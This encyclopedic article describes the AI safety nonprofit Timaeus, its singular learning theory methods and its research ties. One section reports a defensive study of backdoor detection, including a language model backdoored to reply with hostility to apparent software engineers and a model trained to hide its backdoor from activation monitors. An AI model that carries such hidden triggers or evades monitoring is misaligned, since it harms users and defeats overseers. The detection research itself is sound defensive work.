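# Timaeus's relations with other interpretability and alignment organizations

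## Timaeus, singular learning theory and its university partners

Timaeus was an AI safety nonprofit that operated under its own name from October 2023 to mid-2026. It worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and interpretability (the study of what a trained neural network computes internally). It approached both through singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded.

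Timaeus launched with a core team of four. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, directed research. Jesse Hoogland was executive director and Stan van Wingerden ran operations and finances; both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy and outreach. The staff worked remotely and met at workshops. By early 2025 Timaeus had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year ahead. In June 2026 its leaders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution.

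Planning for Timaeus began in June 2023, four months before its launch. The mathematics it relied on was much older, and nearly all of it came from universities.

### Why counting parameters misleads

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different functions, which is true of a straight line with a slope and an intercept but often not of a neural network. In a model that predicts y = a·b·x, for example, only the product of a and b matters, so a = 2 and b = 3 give the same function as a = 1 and b = 6, as do infinitely many other pairs. Real networks have this redundancy at every hidden neuron of the common ReLU type, which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. Multiplying all the parameters leading into such a neuron by ten and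 dividing the weights leading out of it by ten leaves the network's output unchanged.

The consequences are easiest to see in the loss landscape, a model's error plotted as a surface over all possible parameter settings. In a classical model, this surface is a round bowl with a single best setting at the bottom. In the a·b·x model, if the true slope is zero, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal, so the lowest points form two lines that cross at the origin, which is a singularity. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting and updates it as data arrive. Watanabe proved that the geometry around singularities governs how well such a learner generalizes.

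Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, explained what this does to the usual way of penalizing complexity. Bayesian statistics scores a model by the probability it gives to the observed data. For classical models, the negative logarithm of that probability is roughly

nL + (d/2)·log n

where n is the number of training examples, L the average loss at the best setting and d the number of parameters. Lower is better, so the second term works as a fine for complexity. With d in the millions, the fine would rule out almost every deep network, yet deep networks predict well. Murfet and colleagues traced the mistake to the approximation behind the formula, which holds only where the loss is quadratic near its minimum. Watanabe's general result puts a number λ, the learning coefficient, in the place of d/2. The two are equal in a classical model. In a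 singular model that can represent the truth exactly, λ never exceeds d/2 and may be far smaller.

The corrected formula also describes a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity. When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower learning coefficient λ, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) credits to Watanabe under the name internal model selection. If the simpler solution has a loss higher by ΔL and a λ lower by Δλ, the learner prefers it only while n·ΔL is smaller than Δλ·log n. Since n grows faster than log n, the learner switches to the more accurate solution given enough data. In SLT, sudden switches of this kind are called phase transitions, and Timaeus set out to find them in the training of real networks through its first research programme, developmental interpretability.

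### The local learning coefficient and its estimator

Watanabe's λ is defined for a family of models relative to a given true distribution, but interpretability researchers need a number for the one network that training produced. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) provides that number by restricting the definition of λ to a neighbourhood of the trained parameters, written w\*.

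V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the loss at w\*. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Lau and colleagues give two examples with two parameters each, which a parameter count could not distinguish. When the loss is w₁² + w₂², a round bowl, the LLC is 1, so making ε ten thousand times smaller leaves one ten-thousandth of the area. When the loss is w₁²·w₂⁴, which has long flat valleys, the LLC is 1/4, and the same change leaves a tenth of the area. The LLC can also be read as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. A lower LLC means that many settings near w\* do almost equally well, and the solution is simpler in SLT's sense.

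For most networks nobody can compute this exponent exactly, so it has to come from sampling. The estimator is

estimated LLC = n·β·(average sampled loss − loss at w\*), with β = 1/log n.

It rests on a theorem that Watanabe published in 2013. The theorem concerns parameter settings drawn from a Bayesian posterior in which the data's influence is reduced by a factor β, called the inverse temperature. When β = 1/log n, the average of n times the loss over these settings is close to n times the loss at w\*, plus λ·log n. Subtracting n times the loss at w\* and dividing by log n therefore gives approximately λ.

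1. Start a copy of the network at w\*.
2. Take a random batch of training data and move the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss on it. Add a pull back towards w\*, so that the copy stays in the neighbourhood, and some Gaussian noise, so that it explores.
3. Record the loss on the batch and repeat for thousands of steps.
4. Throw away the early steps, during which the loss is still climbing to its plateau. Average the rest, subtract the loss at w\*, and multiply by n·β.

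With a million training examples, n·β is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimated LLC of about 724. If randomly perturbing the weights barely raises the loss, the estimate is small.

The procedure is sensitive to its settings. Lau and colleagues warn that steps that are too short lead to underestimates, while steps that are too long can make the calculation diverge. The estimate can also be negative if the copy moves into a region with a lower loss than its starting point.

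### From Watanabe to Melbourne

Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in 2001, and his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* remains the standard reference. Deep learning researchers gave his work little attention. Murfet and colleagues explicitly tried to change that in a 2020 paper, three years before Timaeus was founded. All six authors, including the statistician Susan Wei, belonged to Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics.

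The LLC has the same origin. Edmund Lau, a doctoral student at Melbourne, wrote the first version with Murfet and Wei and released it in August 2023 as *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*. It made two practical improvements to Watanabe's 2013 method. It added a pull towards w\*, which made the measurement local, and used small batches instead of the whole dataset at every step, which made it computationally feasible. At its launch, Timaeus listed the paper among the outputs it had contributed to. Four months later, its first progress update noted that the work on its first two papers had been mostly or entirely complete before October. The other paper was *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), by Zhongtian Chen, Lau, Jake Mendel, Wei and Murfet. Murfet was the only member of Timaeus's core team who co-wrote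 either paper.

The 2023 version lacked good evidence that the estimator measured the right quantity. The estimator had recovered a known learning coefficient only in toy models with two parameters. Its estimates were stable in models of about two million parameters, but that did not establish that they were accurate.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) took up that problem. Zach Furman listed Timaeus as his affiliation, and Lau listed Melbourne. They used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices and apply no other operation. Such a network can only compute a linear function, but its loss landscape is complicated, and the mathematician Aoyagi had just derived an exact formula for its learning coefficient. Furman and Lau generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100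 million, and compared the estimates with the formula. The estimates agreed closely with the formula across the whole range. They also agreed with it when ordinary training had to find the minimum first, as it does in practice.

Two further checks used ordinary ReLU networks. In one with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, the small-batch sampler and a slower standard method gave nearly the same answer on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The estimate also stayed the same when Furman and Lau rescaled neighbouring layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which does not change the function the network computes. This second result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the sampler needed a correction for the rescaling, and they set it by hand from the factor they had applied. In a real network, one would have to learn the correction.

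The main test has limits too. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best settings, whereas the experiment measured the LLC at one such setting chosen at random. Furman and Lau expected the values to be close but could not be certain. The largest size class contained only 54 networks, against about 100 in most of the others, and the sampler diverged in some runs. More importantly, success in linear networks does not guarantee success in nonlinear ones, for which no comparable formula existed. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), which cites the LLC paper, partly addresses that gap by deriving upper bounds for some small networks at their singular points. These bounds can show that an estimate is too high, but not that it is correct. For image and language models, it is therefore sensible to use the LLC for comparison. Lau and colleagues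 recommend comparing values between models that differ in only one respect, such as the learning rate.

*From Global to Local* (2025) later tested the estimator a second time, benchmarking several samplers on deep linear networks of 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Samplers that adapt their step size to each parameter, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, looked better than the plain version, though less clearly in the smallest networks.

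The authorship of Lau's 2023 paper has since changed. Timaeus describes the published version as a merger of two earlier papers, and it now includes Furman and Lau's experiments. Its five authors are Lau and Murfet at Melbourne, Furman and George Wang at Timaeus, and Wei, who had moved to Monash University. Melbourne contributed the idea and the estimator, and worked with Timaeus to show that the estimator works at scale.

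Hoogland described a similar division of labour in a late 2024 interview with Filan, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. He said that Murfet had proposed the programme of applying SLT to alignment. Murfet and his students concentrated on the theory, while Timaeus trained models, ran the measurements and tried to apply the tools to larger systems.

### Meetings, joint papers and looser contact

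Researchers in this small field met at four events in 2023. A conference on SLT and alignment took place in Berkeley in June and July, while Timaeus was still being planned. In September, the organizers ran a four-day workshop in Amsterdam with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam. A hackathon followed in Melbourne in October. In November, just after Timaeus launched, a seven-day conference on developmental interpretability in Oxford drew academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and was followed by two days for senior researchers.

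Timaeus also aimed to recruit scientists to AI safety, which it believed was short of senior people. It thought a mathematical subject like SLT could bring established academics into the field. It planned to pilot a course called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" at Melbourne in late 2024.

The launch announcement listed thirteen collaborators, with the caveat that being listed did not imply endorsement of Timaeus. Six were at the University of Melbourne: Wei, Lau, Chen, and the doctoral students Ben Gerraty, Rohan Hitchcock and Will Troiani, who also studied at Sorbonne Paris Nord. Four were at other institutions: Simon Pepin Lehalleur, a mathematician at Amsterdam; Calin Lazaroiu, a mathematical physicist with posts in Madrid and Bucharest; Tom Burns, a neuroscientist at Brown University; and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a research assistant at Cambridge. Furman, Mendel and Liam Carroll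 were independent researchers.

Some of these contacts led to co-authored papers. Besides the LLC paper and the toy-model study, Wei co-wrote *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* with Hoogland, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts, Carroll and Murfet; it appeared in a journal in 2025. Pepin Lehalleur, who had commented on Furman and Lau's draft, led the position paper in which Timaeus set out its research agenda in early 2025. That paper argues that patterns in training data shape the loss landscape, which steers training and so determines which algorithms the model learns. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) lists eight authors for the position paper, including Wei, Farrugia-Roberts and four people from Timaeus: Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Wang and Murfet.

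Lazaroiu, Burns and Gerraty did not co-write the LLC paper, the toy-model study, the position paper or any of the seven publications listed in ML Anthology's *Hoogland, Jesse*. They may well have influenced the work through seminars and conversation, but that would be a looser connection than Wei's or Lau's.

Timaeus's most important academic tie changed in early 2025. Daniel Murfet left academia then to direct research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile on the site of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Murfet, who gave up a tenured post, had until then been a university professor with his own group of students, and papers with him counted as papers with Melbourne. After the move, they were in-house work unless a co-author had a university affiliation.

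Troiani also moved to Resolution. Troiani and Murfet (2026), who had both been at Melbourne three years earlier, gave Resolution as their affiliation in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, published in September 2026. The paper connects the learning coefficient, λ, with a much older idea of simplicity, the length of the computer programs that could have produced the data. It proves an upper bound on that measure in which λ multiplies log n, as it does in Watanabe's formula.

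Joint work with Melbourne continued on a smaller scale. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) tested susceptibilities, one of Timaeus's later tools, on simple idealized computers whose inner workings are known exactly. Susceptibilities measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. Among 38,019 small machines that all solve the same task on a set of test strings, they separated machines that keep accepted and rejected inputs on different internal paths from machines that mix them. Rumi Salazar worked on the paper from the University of Melbourne with a university scholarship. The other three authors, Billy Snikkers, Murfet and Troiani, were by then at Resolution, though most of the work dated from their time at Timaeus. They thanked Hitchcock, one of the Melbourne students on the 2023 list, for help with the sampling.

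## How Timaeus built on Anthropic's published research

Timaeus took many of the networks and questions it worked on from Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, and its mathematics from universities. In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic researchers published studies of superposition, induction heads and influence functions. Timaeus and its partners revisited all three topics using tools from singular learning theory. None of the resulting papers lists an author affiliated with Anthropic.

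### The toy model of superposition

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. In superposition, features share dimensions, so the directions that represent them are no longer at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the network partly registers others as well. If features are rarely active at the same time, interference does little damage, and the benefit of representing more features outweighs it.

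Their model is small enough to draw:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of feature values. The matrix W compresses the list into fewer dimensions, Wᵀ expands it again, and b adds a constant to each output before the ReLU. The network is trained to return its input unchanged. Elhage and colleagues found that the loss often stayed level for a while and then dropped suddenly as the stored features moved into a new geometric arrangement.

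*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, the largely Melbourne-based study of 2023, examined those drops in a version of the model with six features, two hidden dimensions and only one active feature at a time. Because there are two hidden dimensions, each feature is an arrow in a plane. The study derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the loss has zero slope. In the square, the network stores four features as arrows at right angles, which do not interfere, and ignores the other two. In the pentagon it stores five features, and in the hexagon all six. Neighbouring arrows in these two shapes interfere, and negative constants in b cancel part of the interference.

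The hexagon is more accurate than the pentagon, with a loss of 0.048 against 0.069, but more complex, with an LLC of 8.5 against 7. In the pentagon, the unused arrow (two numbers) and its constant in b can vary without affecting the loss. The hexagon fixes all three numbers, and each adds one half to the LLC.

A Bayesian learner prefers whichever of two solutions has the lower free energy, which is roughly n·loss + LLC·log n, where n is the number of training examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simpler solution's loss is 0.01 higher and its LLC is 2 lower. With 1,000 examples, the extra loss adds 10 to the simpler solution's free energy and the extra complexity adds 13.8 to the other's, so the learner prefers the simpler one. With 2,000 examples, the figures are 20 and 15.2, so it prefers the more complex one. The preference changes near n = 1,460.

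Chen and colleagues predicted a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at n = 601 examples. Their calculation included a constant for the learner's initial assumption that weights are small, which penalizes the hexagon's longer arrows. Without this constant, the formula gives about 445, so the smaller terms matter at this scale. They then sampled parameter settings from the actual posterior, using ten datasets for each value of n. The samples shifted from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction.

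Ordinary training matched the theory less well. Starting from a noisy square, some runs passed through the known polygon solutions in steps, and the estimated LLC rose whenever the loss fell. However, no run switched from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may rarely make such a move if the two regions are far apart or a barrier of high loss separates them. They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every transition in training corresponds to a Bayesian one, but not the reverse. Their calculations supported it for most of the transitions they saw and were inconclusive for two, which would occur at values of n too small for the formula to be reliable. The study is therefore good evidence about Bayesian learners but only suggestive about networks trained in practice.

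### Induction heads and the stages of training

Anthropic's work on induction heads allowed a test on real text. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied a circuit that combines two kinds of head. Suppose a text has mentioned Harry Potter and now reaches "Harry" again. A previous-token head in an early layer has already marked "Potter" as a token that follows "Harry". An induction head in a later layer uses that mark to locate "Potter" and raise its probability as the next token. The circuit works even for names that weren't in the training data, which makes it a simple form of in-context learning (learning from the prompt alone). Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads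 form abruptly, early in training, just as in-context learning improves sharply, and called this a phase change.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such changes without deciding in advance what they would be. They trained a language model of Anthropic's design, with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters, and estimated its LLC throughout training. They marked the end of a stage wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off. They did the same for a transformer of about 50,000 parameters that learns linear regression in context. This model sees pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and predicts the output for a new input. After marking the stages, they checked what each model had learned in each one.

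| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0–900: predicts the next token from the current one alone | Steps 0–1,000: makes the best guess that ignores the examples |
| 2 | Steps 900–6,500: learns common short sequences and starts to use word position | Steps 1,000–40,000: learns from the examples in its context |
| 3 | Steps 6,500–8,500: forms previous-token heads; LLC falls | Steps 40,000–126,000: gets worse on unusually large inputs; LLC falls |
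| 4 | Steps 8,500–17,000: forms induction heads and learns in context | Steps 126,000–320,000: the same decline continues; LLC falls |
| 5 | Remaining steps: no significant change found | Remaining steps: no significant change found |

The language model formed Anthropic's circuit over two stages. The LLC separated these stages even though it contains no information about attention heads. The heads had begun to work together even earlier, in stage 2, before any change could be measured in the model's outputs. Other training runs divided into similar stages. In the regression model, simpler measures of curvature did not show the boundaries clearly. Hoogland and colleagues present the two models as case studies and do not claim that changes in the LLC cause changes in the model.

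The phrase "phase transition" is ambiguous. In singular learning theory, it means a jump in the Bayesian posterior as the number of examples grows. In writing about training, it often means any sudden change as the number of steps grows. Chen and colleagues had already distinguished the two and acknowledged that neither implies the other. Hoogland and colleagues instead write about "developmental stages", which they define by the LLC curve, and call the link to Bayesian learning an analogy. The stages need not be sudden, and one in the regression model lasts 194,000 steps.

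The newer term deals with the loose wording, but the gap between theory and training remains. In the usual Bayesian transition, the LLC rises and a lower loss compensates for it, but in three of the stages in the table the LLC fell. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but they regard a full explanation as an open problem.

### From whole models to single heads

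An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapted the measurement in two ways. The weight-refined LLC perturbs the weights of one attention head and freezes the rest. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code, instead of the full training mixture.

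They applied both to the sixteen heads of the same 3-million-parameter design. Heads that did the same job had LLC curves of similar shape, and standard clustering algorithms sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' functions. Among the second-layer heads, those that had memorized many common word sequences ended with higher values than those that followed a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets.

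Two induction heads finished training with almost the same weight-refined LLC, but when the LLC was measured on code, one head had a much higher value. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. For this head, those predictions involved more punctuation and special characters. This is stronger evidence than the clustering because it used a different method to check a prediction based on the LLC. But Wang and colleagues trust only the order of their LLC estimates, not the values.

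### Susceptibilities

The refined LLC still required someone to choose the kind of data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, developed a measure that works for every head and every token at once. The susceptibility of a head to a token in its context is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance over many parameter settings sampled near the trained ones. The quantity φ is the rise in the model's average loss when only that head's weights change, ℓ is the loss on the one token, and L is the average loss. After Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average, a negative value means that damage to the head tends to make the token harder to predict, so the head normally supports that prediction. A positive value means that the head normally suppresses it.

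They computed these values for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers. The leading pattern separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second separated the five heads of the induction circuit from all the others, although the method had no information about which heads belonged to the circuit. This second pattern appeared in all four models they trained from different random starts.

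The work recovered a known circuit from a small signal. The word-boundary pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, while the induction pattern accounted for 1.8% and 0.4%. Someone who did not already know the circuit might have overlooked it.

*Patterning* tested whether the small signal mattered by using it to change training. Wang and Murfet identified the tokens most strongly associated with the induction pattern and retrained the model with those tokens weighted by zero, one, two or four, using four models for each weighting. At zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At double or quadruple weight, they formed sooner, and the quadruple-weighted models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. By changing the data, Timaeus could hasten or largely prevent the formation of the circuit whose timing Olsson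 and colleagues had described.

Another experiment in the same paper had less clear results. It used a bracket-checking task that a network can solve either by counting brackets or by checking that they nest properly. Adding examples that were hard for the nesting method, according to susceptibilities, led all 100 retrained models to count. Examples chosen to make counting harder shifted models towards nesting, but mainly by making nesting easier. Susceptibilities describe the effect of very small changes in the data, and real changes are larger.

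*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared susceptibilities with sparse autoencoders, a method that Anthropic did much to popularize. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, ideally ones that people can interpret. Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters, and sorted them into 510 clusters. The clusters grouped tokens more by function than by spelling. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 drafted labels for the clusters, and the researchers reviewed them.

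Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a sparse-autoencoder feature, meaning the feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on others. Gordon and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this figure. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the smaller model used to find the clusters. Their method also puts each token in a single cluster, whereas several features are usually active on a token at once. The overlap makes it less likely that the patterns are artifacts of either method, but it does not show which method is more useful. In larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, the same clusters remained recognizable, but a new search found only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling becomes harder as models grow.

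### Influence functions without the Hessian

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Anthropic's *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that in larger models the most influential examples tended to be related to the query by meaning more than by shared wording.

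The classical formula for the influence of training example i on a quantity φ, such as the loss on a test question, is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇φ and ∇ℓᵢ are the directions in which φ and the loss on example i rise fastest. H is the Hessian, a table of the loss landscape's curvature in every pair of directions, and the formula uses its inverse. For a model with 3 million parameters, the table has 9 trillion entries. It also has no inverse if the landscape is flat in some direction, because inverting it would mean dividing by zero curvature. Neural networks have many flat directions. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small amount to every curvature. Grosse and colleagues also used EK-FAC, an approximation that handles each layer separately.

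Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, removed the Hessian altogether. Their team came from Timaeus, the Technical University of Munich, the University of Colorado Boulder and the University of Melbourne. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) replaces the single trained network with a cloud of nearby settings, sampled in the same way as for the LLC. If example i counts more, settings with a high loss on it become less probable, and the average of φ over the cloud shifts at a rate of

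BIF = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

To compute the BIF, one records the losses on the training example and the test question at each sampled setting, then takes the negative of their covariance. If the two losses rise and fall together, the BIF is negative, so giving the example more weight should reduce the loss on the question. When the landscape has no flat directions, the leading term of the BIF is the classical formula. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the same covariance, without the minus sign, to measure how similarly a model treats two inputs.

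The standard test of an influence method is to retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and compare the results with the method's predictions. For a network of about 2 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the BIF predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with less data and slightly worse with more. EK-FAC was about five times faster. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the BIF did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

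The BIF's main advantage is speed on large models. On the largest Pythia models in the comparison, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, with the same peak memory. The comparison favours the BIF because it involved only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. EK-FAC starts with a large computation that it can reuse for many queries, whereas the BIF has to run the model on every training example and every query for each sampled setting. Kreer and colleagues have therefore shown that the BIF is practical for a small number of detailed questions about a large language model, such as which individual tokens influence one another. The comparison did not measure accuracy, because retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so it is still uncertain whether the BIF's answers there are as reliable as EK-FAC's.

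In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter defended the classical method against Timaeus's argument that influence functions assume a single, isolated minimum, which neural networks never have. The commenter replied that *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), by Mlodozeniec, Grosse and colleagues, derives the same formula in another way. It follows the effect of one extra example through training step by step, treating each step as approximately linear. If training settles at a local minimum, the accumulated effect approaches the classical formula, except in directions where the loss is flat.

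The defence weakens Timaeus's theoretical objection because it requires only a local minimum, not a unique one. It does not reduce the computation needed to work with the Hessian or settle what happens in the flat directions, which are central to singular learning theory. The two sides' methods are also more closely related than the exchange suggests. Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as a special case of Mlodozeniec's framework and show that the classical formula with damping is the first term in an expansion of their own.

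## How other researchers use and dispute Timaeus's methods

Researchers make the strongest use of Timaeus's work when they run one of its estimators on a new problem. Kreer and colleagues designed the BIF to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, and in 2026 computer scientists in Melbourne used it to detect sabotaged models. Other researchers have adapted the mathematics behind the estimators, and some cite the work only as background.

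### A backdoor detector built on the BIF

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains an attacker's trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern in a photograph. Most general-purpose detectors look for unusual activity inside the network, so an attacker can evade them by training the model to keep its internal activity looking normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) perturbed the weights instead. As in the BIF, they recorded losses at sampled parameter settings, both on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. The model uses different mechanisms to process triggered inputs than trusted ones, so the loss on a triggered input correlates only weakly with the losses on trusted inputs.

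This required some changes to the BIF. A defender may have neither the training data nor the correct answers, so the method replaces the training data with the trusted set and the correct answers with the model's own predictions. It also uses correlation instead of covariance, because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary widely and inflate the covariance.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on image classifiers, using seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. Their score is 1 for a defence that blocks every attack without reducing accuracy and 0.5 for one that does nothing. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version that evaluates inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. A version that compares test inputs within a batch averaged 0.97. With 0.1% poisoned, the best single-input version scored 0.63 and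 the batch version 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence.

The detector's results on language models are more striking. In one test, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had a backdoor that made it reply with hostility whenever the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The detector ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one 98% of the time, against 76% for the best alternative. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that monitor internal activity, the figures were 100% and 91%.

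The image scores somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they use whichever alarm threshold gave the best result, and a real defender could not know that threshold. But the best existing defence was scored the same way, and the language-model figures do not depend on a threshold. The method is also slower than competing ones, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less compute.

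All three worked in computing at the University of Melbourne, while Murfet's group was in the mathematics school. None gave a Timaeus affiliation, though they thanked Zach Furman, who had worked on the LLC at Timaeus, for discussions. Timaeus had wanted to build a backdoor detector itself. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, its 2024 request for $670,000, proposed one based on the data-refined LLC, but Timaeus received $80,680 and never built it. In August 2026, Timaeus described the BIF detector as someone else's independent work. That is a fair description of the authorship, although the two groups were in contact.

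### Testing the LLC against a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* whether the parts of a model that matter most for a task are also the parts whose weights are most tightly constrained. They studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets in the right order. They first identified a five-stage circuit for the task by intervening on the model's components, without using SLT. They then measured the loss landscape around each of the model's 144 components, using all 154 saved checkpoints from its training.

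The two descriptions partly agreed. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in the curvature around a component correlated with changes in its effect on the task, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more informative about individual components, but it did not track the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

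Ji and colleagues also found that the sampler, with its usual settings, moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights toward their original values strongly enough to prevent this made the samples reflect only the pull, not the model. The researchers therefore sampled only from a region where the predictions stayed the same.

This bears on Timaeus's early 2025 report that it had scaled its techniques to billions of parameters and removed its main concerns about tractability. Its evidence was that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements, but a sampler that moves too far can give measurements that are consistent and wrong. Ji and colleagues' result means that researchers should check how far their samples have moved before interpreting an estimate. It does not invalidate other large-scale estimates, because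 they examined only one model, which solves the bracket task imperfectly.

Smaller studies have also used the LLC. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) applied Lau and colleagues' method of estimating it to networks that learn to satisfy physical equations. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested how the LLC changes as a learning problem gets harder. Timaeus's open-source package, devinterp, makes such measurements easier, but papers that use it are not always evidence of outside interest. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) used version 0.2.2, and Timaeus counts that paper among its own research.

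The clearest outside uses come from universities, and links to other AI safety organizations are weaker. Jake Mendel, who co-wrote the toy-model study, had moved to Apollo Research by 2024, but this personal link is not evidence that Apollo uses the LLC. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organization FAR.AI, credited Timaeus with helping popularize the study of networks throughout training. As an example, he cited the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. That team shared Timaeus's interest in how networks develop, but studying this does not require SLT.

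### Adapted mathematics and shared ancestry

Some researchers study the mathematics of the LLC. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes it exactly for models with two parameters. The algorithm requires no sampling, but language models have far more than two parameters.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) departs further from the original by estimating the volume of good parameter settings itself, over the full range of tolerances for error, whereas the LLC describes only how fast that volume shrinks. The estimate can be used to compare unrelated networks and, according to the paper, takes far less computation than waiting for the LLC sampler to settle. The two methods measure different properties, since two regions can have the same LLC and very different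 volumes.

A resemblance to Timaeus's work can also come from a common source. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, studies "susceptibilities" and uses the identity

d/dβ E[f] = Cov(f, ℓ)

Here f is any quantity that depends on the parameters, ℓ is the log-likelihood of the data, and β controls how strongly the data influence the posterior. The identity gives the change in the average of f when all the data are given slightly more weight. The BIF applies the same principle to a single training example. But Plummer builds the theory from Watanabe's quantities and ideas from statistical physics, and defines a susceptibility differently from Timaeus, as β times the variance of f. The paper is therefore better evidence of interest in Watanabe than of Timaeus's influence.

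### Two projects with the UK AI Security Institute

In early 2025, Timaeus announced two joint projects with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and planned to complete both by April. One, "singular psychometrics", was meant to find out whether researchers could use SLT to distinguish a model that had memorized the answers to a test from one that had learned to solve the problems. The other was about how far a model can be compressed, which matters for security because a smaller file of weights is easier to steal.

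Timaeus never published its singular psychometrics project. It later explained that other researchers had independently taken up some of the main ideas, which reduced the project's value. Some of what remained went into the compression project, which led to a paper in October 2025.

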